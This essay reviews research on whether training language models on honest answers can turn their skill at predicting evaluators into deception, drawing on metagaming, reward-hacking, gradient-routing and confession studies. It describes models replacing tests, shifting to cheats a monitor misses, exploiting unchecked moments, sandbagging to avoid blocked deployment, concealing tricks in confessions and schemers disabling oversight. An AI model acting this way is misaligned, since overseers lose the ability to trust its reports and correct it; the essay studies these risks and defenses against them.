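Results from training and testing do not match what many people see when they use the finished models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. But some programmers who use the model every day say they almost never see it cheat.

According to one proposed explanation, training can produce fixed habits as well as a flexible pursuit of reward, and only the latter adapts to what the model learns about its situation. Some models, for instance, repeatedly describe themselves as honest, presumably because a grader rewarded it. If a user explains that this is irritating, the model will agree, accurately explain why, and do it again. A model trying to please that user, or to please a grader that took the user's reaction into account,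 would stop. On this account, the faults people notice in everyday use are mostly habits, while flexible pursuit of reward appears mainly in situations that look like graded tasks.

The distinction matters for deception because only flexible pursuit needs a working model of the evaluator. Suppose a model has learned to end every report on a code repair with "I found no other cases", whether or not it has looked. The sentence may mislead the reviewer, but the model can produce it without predicting anything about her. This habit resembles one of shard theory's twitches that happened to keep earning reward, and strengthening the model's predictions of evaluators would do little to reinforce it. In contrast, a model that worked out that the reviewer never searches the code herself, and made the claim only to her, would be using evaluator-modeling to deceive.

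The planted-belief experiments are good evidence that o3 had more than habits. A habit formed during reinforcement learning could not have led one copy to favour single quotation marks and another double ones, because the copies differed only in what they had just read about the grader and the other parties. One of the researchers who worked on metagaming makes this argument in reply to the proposal, which he thinks relies too heavily on one person's experience. He adds that cheating in ordinary coding work is fairly common.

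The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. The proposal is only that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants in some contexts and not others. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might pursue reward on agentic tasks that resemble its training, but in conversation rely on simple rules about pleasing the user.

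Whether metagaming is a useful category is also disputed. What counts as outside the task depends on what the person who wrote it had in mind. One person who asks for a program may expect the model to consider how the program will be tested, since that is part of knowing what a good program is, while another who makes the same request may find such reasoning suspicious. The model can't know which reading is intended without thinking about the person who made the request, and that might count as metagaming too.

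The metagaming researcher concedes that the definition is loose but thinks it describes something real, such as a model deciding not to break a rule because an unmentioned monitor may be watching. But when a model explains a repair, thinking about what the reviewer will check may be the most helpful thing it can do. The o3 figures for metagaming may therefore combine reasoning that improves answers with reasoning about what the model can get away with, and they do not show which grew faster.

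An experiment at Anthropic supports the idea that flexible pursuit depends on context. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large, varied set of real reward hacks. The model then took actions it believed would score well, even when they were harmful, deceptive or clearly unwanted, but it appeared aligned when nothing suggested a reward or a grader. Because this model had practised cheating directly, the experiment cannot show that rewarding honest work would produce the same split.

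It is also unclear which feature of the context matters. Tasks that look graded tend to be long and unsupervised, whereas in everyday programming a person usually checks the work every few minutes. Some users report that models behave well under close supervision but disable tests or hard-code the expected answers when left alone for hours. Researchers could separate the effects of apparent grading and supervision by asking a model to fix the same code as a scored exercise and as an ordinary request, with and without someone checking in, and comparing how truthfully it reports a failure.

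## From the ability to deceive to a tendency to deceive

Even a model that predicts the reviewer's beliefs perfectly will deceive her only if it has some tendency to choose explanations she will accept over true ones. There are good reasons to expect training on honest answers to keep this tendency weak, but each depends on conditions that may not hold.

### Why honest training might keep deception rare

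As in the three-answer example, rewarding an honest explanation can also strengthen the preference for honesty, and this preference may spread to other situations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden misaligned objectives in adversarial tests. If honesty usually carries over this well, better evaluator-modeling would mostly produce better honest explanations.

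However, the model may have answered honestly to win its grader's approval rather than from a preference for honesty. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They compare this to a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. A wider range of tasks that reward honesty may not reveal the difference, because a model that predicts its grader correctly will score well on those too.

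When honesty and approval-seeking lead to different answers, an honest model can still score better if the approval-seeking model often misjudges what the reviewer will accept and gets caught. But this advantage shrinks as evaluator-modeling improves, and rewarding honest answers may contribute to that improvement.

Shard theory offers another reason for optimism, because shards become active in situations like those that formed them. A model that learned to predict the reviewer while explaining working repairs would make such predictions most readily when explaining other working repairs. But a failed repair involves the same reviewer, similar code and the same request for an explanation, so it would probably trigger the same predictions. According to *Shard Theory*, computations can also link up and respond to a wider range of inputs. In its example, a baby's crying brings a lollipop close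 enough to trigger the reaching routine, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. A drive to finish tasks might likewise come to trigger predictions of what the reviewer will accept.

The theory also describes how an agent can protect its existing preferences. Someone who dislikes their own egoistic streak might turn down a place at a top law school because they expect life there to strengthen it. Similarly, a model with a strong preference for honesty might avoid trying deceptive explanations, so training would have none to reinforce. This requires the model to foresee how training could change it, and a model that wanted approval could use the same foresight to protect that preference.

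A model that can predict what the reviewer believes can also use that ability to correct her. If she thinks a passing test covers the date bug, the model can tell her that it doesn't, which makes her harder to mislead. But training will encourage such corrections only if she rewards them. Suppose she gives the repair a 9 while she believes the test covers the bug, and a 6 once she learns that it doesn't. Explanations that omit the correction will then have the higher advantage, and the model can write them without stating anything false. If she gave credit for corrections, or ran the program before scoring it, explanations that include the correction could have the higher advantage.

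### When deception starts to earn reward

Reviewers also penalize the deception they catch. Whether that is enough depends on how much they catch, as the example below illustrates with invented numbers.

Suppose a repair has failed. A deceptive explanation earns +1 if the reviewer misses the deception and −1 if she catches it. Let c now stand for the chance that she catches it. On average, a deceptive explanation earns

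(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

Deception's average advantage is 1 − 2c minus the average reward for explanations of failed repairs. If that average reward is 0.8, training strengthens deception when c is below 0.10.

Early in training, the model's occasional deceptive explanations are clumsy, and the reviewer catches 30% of them. They earn 0.4 on average, so their advantage is −0.4 and training makes them rarer. Meanwhile, rewards for honest explanations improve the model's predictions of what the reviewer believes and checks. If she eventually catches only 5% of deceptive explanations, they earn 0.9 on average and their advantage becomes +0.1. From then on, training rewards deception directly. The claim that deception was never rewarded on balance would be true only for the first phase of such a run.

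In this example, the model can develop a tendency to deceive even without a dishonest motive at the start, as long as it deceives occasionally and becomes good enough at predicting the reviewer that c falls below the threshold.

The threshold is half the difference between 1 and the average reward. Since nearly all explanations are honest, the average depends mostly on how the reviewer scores an honest report of failure.

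| Average reward when a repair has failed | Deception pays if c is below | Advantage of deception at c = 0.30 | Advantage of deception at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.025 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.70 |

A model can gain little by deceiving a reviewer who gives nearly full marks for admitting failure. If she gives only 0.20 for the admission, she encourages deception even if she catches three in ten attempts.

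Better evaluator-modeling should also help the model report failure in a way the reviewer finds useful. If this raised the average reward from 0.80 to 0.92 while c fell to 0.05, deceptive explanations would still earn slightly less than average. So better predictions can turn the ability to deceive into a tendency to deceive in this way only if they help deceptive explanations considerably more than honest ones.

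The training rule also matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make a small gain count as much as a large loss. Suppose the model writes eight explanations of a failed repair. Seven are honest and score exactly 0.8, and the eighth is deceptive. The deceptive one's advantage will be about +2.65 if the reviewer misses the deception and −2.65 if she catches it. Training would then strengthen deception on average whenever the catch rate c is below 0.50, so a catch rate of 30% would not discourage it. The effect is weaker when honest explanations receive varied scores, and developers can avoid it by leaving out the division.

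### How rarity slows the change

Even when deception is rewarded, it becomes more common only slowly if the model rarely tries it. Suppose a model chooses between one honest and one deceptive explanation, and is trained with a step size of 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation. If deception has an advantage of +0.1, the model has to write about 35 deceptive explanations before it deceives twice as often. This takes about 2,500 failed repairs if the model starts by deceiving in 1% of cases, and about 250,000 if it starts at 0.01%.

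Penalties in the first phase can therefore provide lasting protection. If deception begins at 1% and has an advantage of −0.4 for the first 10,000 failed repairs, it falls to about 0.11%. If its advantage then changes to +0.1, it takes another 40,000 failed repairs to return to 1%. Training might end before then, and if the model had stopped deceiving altogether, there would be no deception for training to reinforce.

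But rare behaviour can grow quickly. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, or by removing the rule that it may use each number only once. A monitor detected only the replaced tests. At the start, the model replaced the test in 2.0% of attempts and removed the rule in 1.6%. When the researchers penalized the cheating the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing tests but learned to remove the rule in about 26% of attempts. Anyone who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

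The model could have learned this without representing anything about the monitor, simply because one kind of cheating kept earning reward. The experiment shows that penalties can shift a model towards misbehaviour that goes undetected, but it does not show that better evaluator-modeling caused the shift.

### What a better evaluator can do

The reviewer can raise c by checking more. Suppose she catches 5% of deceptive explanations by reading them, and also runs a random 10% of the programs. Running a program always reveals a failed repair, so she now catches 14.5%, and the advantage of deception drops from +0.10 to −0.09. Running slightly more than 5% of the programs would be enough to make it negative. The model's understanding of her beliefs doesn't help it pass this check, because the result doesn't depend on what she believes.

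She could also increase the penalty. If she scored a caught deception at −5 instead of −1, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 3%. But she would give the same penalty to any honest explanation she mistook for a deceptive one, which might teach the model not to admit anything that looks suspicious.

Random checks lose much of their value if the model can predict when they will happen. Suppose the reviewer runs half the programs and catches 60% of deceptions when she does, but none when she doesn't. Her average catch rate is 30%, but a model that can predict when she will skip the check can deceive her then with no risk of being caught.

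*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) reports this behaviour in a small network that moved around a grid with one wanted and one unwanted goal square. The network's input showed whether the reward system could tell which square it had reached. The network lost a point if it reached the unwanted square and the system could tell, and gained a point if it reached a goal square in any other case. Under ordinary training, it learned to avoid the unwanted square when the system could tell, and to go there when the square was nearby and the system couldn't tell. The rewards were almost the same as the reviewer's, although the network wasn't deceiving anyone.

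*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, feedback from people who see only part of what happened always produces models that make their performance look better than it is, take unnecessary steps to make an impression, or both.

### Which motives training favours

These calculations concern how often a model deceives, but not why. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict which motives training will produce when several lead to the same answers.

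It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what an AI does. A pattern's actions can earn reward, which leads training to strengthen the pattern. It then has influence over what the AI does after release, and that influence has further effects on the world. The patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions in training do most to secure their own later influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds that could do this about equally well:

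- **Fitness-seekers** want this influence itself, or something that leads to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that influence would help them achieve, so they pursue reward as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward, such as a tendency to mention passing tests and another to agree with users.

All three would mislead the reviewer in training if doing so reliably earned more reward, but they could behave very differently afterwards. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward when they became available, while a kludge would probably not try strategies very different from those it had practised. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance.

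Since the three earn about the same reward, other factors must determine which one training produces. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge because training can reinforce it in more situations. But a schemer also needs to reason that it should pursue reward only while this serves its longer-term aim. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might atrophy if the AI never uses it in training, leaving a fitness-seeker.

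This argument has a gap similar to the one in the argument that deception stays weak without practice. A plain policy gradient doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the answers, so disuse alone would not make the reasoning fade. Other learning would have to overwrite it, or something like a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step would have to weaken it. Neither would weaken evaluator-modeling much, because the AI uses it constantly to give honest explanations. An AI could therefore lose the reasoning that makes it a schemer but keep the ability to make the predictions a schemer would need.

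An honest motive can also survive selection. It earns less reward only where a deceptive answer would score better, which may be rare. If 5% of repairs fail and deception earns 0.1 more in those cases, honesty earns 0.005 less per repair on average. With a difference this small, the model's preferences from before reinforcement learning could decide the outcome. Developers can also try to shrink the difference. Inoculation prompting, a method related to recontextualization, tells a model during training that it may misbehave, and Redwood Research thinks such methods can help well-intentioned motives earn close to the maximum reward.

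Trying to remove bad motives can make the remaining ones harder to find. Developers can look for such motives with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer an AI complete control over its own weights and training inside an isolated computer. A model motivated only by its current reward should give itself the maximum reward. But if developers trained models not to do this, a reward-seeker might simply learn to treat the offer as false. Selection could also favour a motive that leads the model to give up reward now so that the motive keeps its influence later, and this would be harder to detect.

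*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* argues that reward-seekers that care about rewards beyond the current task should find it easier than other schemers to keep their motive through training. To keep it, they would have to understand how their overseers might detect and change it, and pursuing reward already requires them to model the oversight process. This is the objection from shared parts applied to a model that already has the wrong motive. The post also considers three kinds of reward-seeker that might appear in the near future. Its estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements, are 55% for those that care only about the current task, 25% for those that care about later rewards and protect this motive, and 20% for those that care about later rewards but do not protect it.

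Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current misalignment increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, and that fitness-seekers are in many ways safer than schemers. This fits the finding that the behavior of late o3 checkpoints depended heavily on what they believed their grader rewarded. But the behavioral selection model does not show that rewarding honest answers produces fitness-seekers. It also leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says might matter more than anything the model includes.

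### Confining updates to chosen parts

If honest and deceptive answers rely on some of the same parts of a network, developers might try to control where training stores what it learns from each. Gradient routing controls which weights an example can update, unlike self-other overlap training, which changed how a model represents itself and others. The network processes every example as usual, but when training calculates the update, a mask blocks or reduces the changes to certain weights.

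Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this while training a language model from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they let only one number in the activations of certain layers carry the update. That number also came to represent related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once part of the network has learned something useful for a wider task, it also helps with unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network is under less pressure to learn the same thing.

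In another experiment, they routed 20 words related to viruses into one region of a network, then deleted the region. After retraining on ordinary text and two documents about biology, the network's prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biological text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Gradient routing can therefore reduce a model's knowledge, not just discourage the model from using it, although deleting the region also did some general damage.

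In the grid experiment, the researchers routed what the network learned about the wanted and unwanted squares into separate modules, then used only the module for the wanted one. When the reward system could identify 5% of the squares, this method worked about as well as the others did with six times as much oversight.

Ward and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning on language models. They added two small sets of neurons, called RETAIN and FORGET, to a model whose original weights they kept fixed. They trained only FORGET on attempts that the monitor flagged as cheating, and trained both sets on all other attempts. At intervals, they also trained RETAIN alone on a separate set of coding problems. After training, they deleted FORGET.

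The monitor never reduced the reward for cheating, so the model gained nothing by hiding from it. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted FORGET. Afterwards, it hardly cheated, and in a version where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model. When the researchers used the same neurons without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after they deleted FORGET.

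The monitor's blind spot did little harm here because the model first learned a detectable cheat that earned full reward, so training did little to encourage others. But routing also reduced undetected cheating in some smaller experiments where such cheating occurred throughout training. In one, a small model earned extra reward for answering questions about colour with words such as "actually" or "indeed", and the monitor missed "indeed". Penalties taught the model to say "indeed" consistently, while routing followed by deletion reduced both detected and undetected words. Absorption might explain this, but Ward and colleagues say their evidence for it is weak.

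They also trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding work. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, but they labelled only a fifth of those. When they later told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of the 99 test tasks. A model trained on the same data with all the cheating removed cheated on about 30% of the tasks when told to. They trained only one model with each method and present the result as evidence of a change in tendency. The result doesn't establish that the model had lost the ability to cheat.

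The main experiments in both papers concern cheating, digits, topics and goal squares, and none tests evaluator-modeling. If developers used routing on the model that explains repairs, FORGET might learn the preference for deceptive explanations. But the model would use its predictions of the reviewer in honest explanations too, so RETAIN would also learn them. The original weights would also still contain whatever the model learned about people in pretraining. Deleting FORGET could reduce the model's tendency to deceive but would probably leave much of its ability to do so.

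Routing evaluator-modeling into FORGET would remove more of the capacity to deceive, but it would also make honest explanations worse. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing might make this trade-off less severe.

### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI has tried separating the rewards instead of the parts. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists what the answer should have done, states whether it did so, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. If the model admits that it cheated, it earns reward for the confession and keeps any reward it got by cheating.

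OpenAI tested this on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Most of these failures occurred when the model seemed confused about whether it had complied.

In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged the results. The model learned to fool the judge, for example by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during the same training run, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

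Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing expected rewards. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model can either deny what it did or explain it. If a denial fools the judge half the time, telling the truth earns more if the judge can verify it more than half the time. This should often be possible, since the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests.

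Better evaluator-modeling could make denial earn more reward than confession. For example, if the cheating is subtle and the judge accepts 97% of denials but understands and believes only 95% of true confessions, denial would earn slightly more. Confession is therefore safest for obvious cheating, which is easy to prove, and less reliable when an explanation is misleading in a way that is hard to describe.

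Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to report this as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. On a test of sandbagging, however, confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the confessions counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did this to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment. That motive is what a developer would most need to know to predict what the model would do elsewhere.

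Whether a model confesses honestly also depends on which rewards it cares about. A model that cares only about the reward for the confession has good reason to tell the truth. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a model that cares about later rewards might conceal a successful trick so that developers don't fix the weakness it used.

As OpenAI says of confessions, "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." In the illustration with the failed repair, deception in the main answer would still have an advantage of +0.1. Developers could use the confession to improve the tests or the reviewer's instructions, which would raise c in later training. If they instead subtracted points from the main answer whenever the model confessed, they would create an incentive for the model to stop confessing.

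Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a test of whether confession training improves evaluator-modeling or makes deceptive main answers more convincing. It could, because writing a confession that a judge can verify requires some idea of what the judge will check, and the same weights produce the confession and the main answer. *Split Personality Training* avoids this risk by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. What the reporter learns about its judge therefore can't help the main answer deceive anyone, but any preference for honesty it learns won't carry over to the main answer either.
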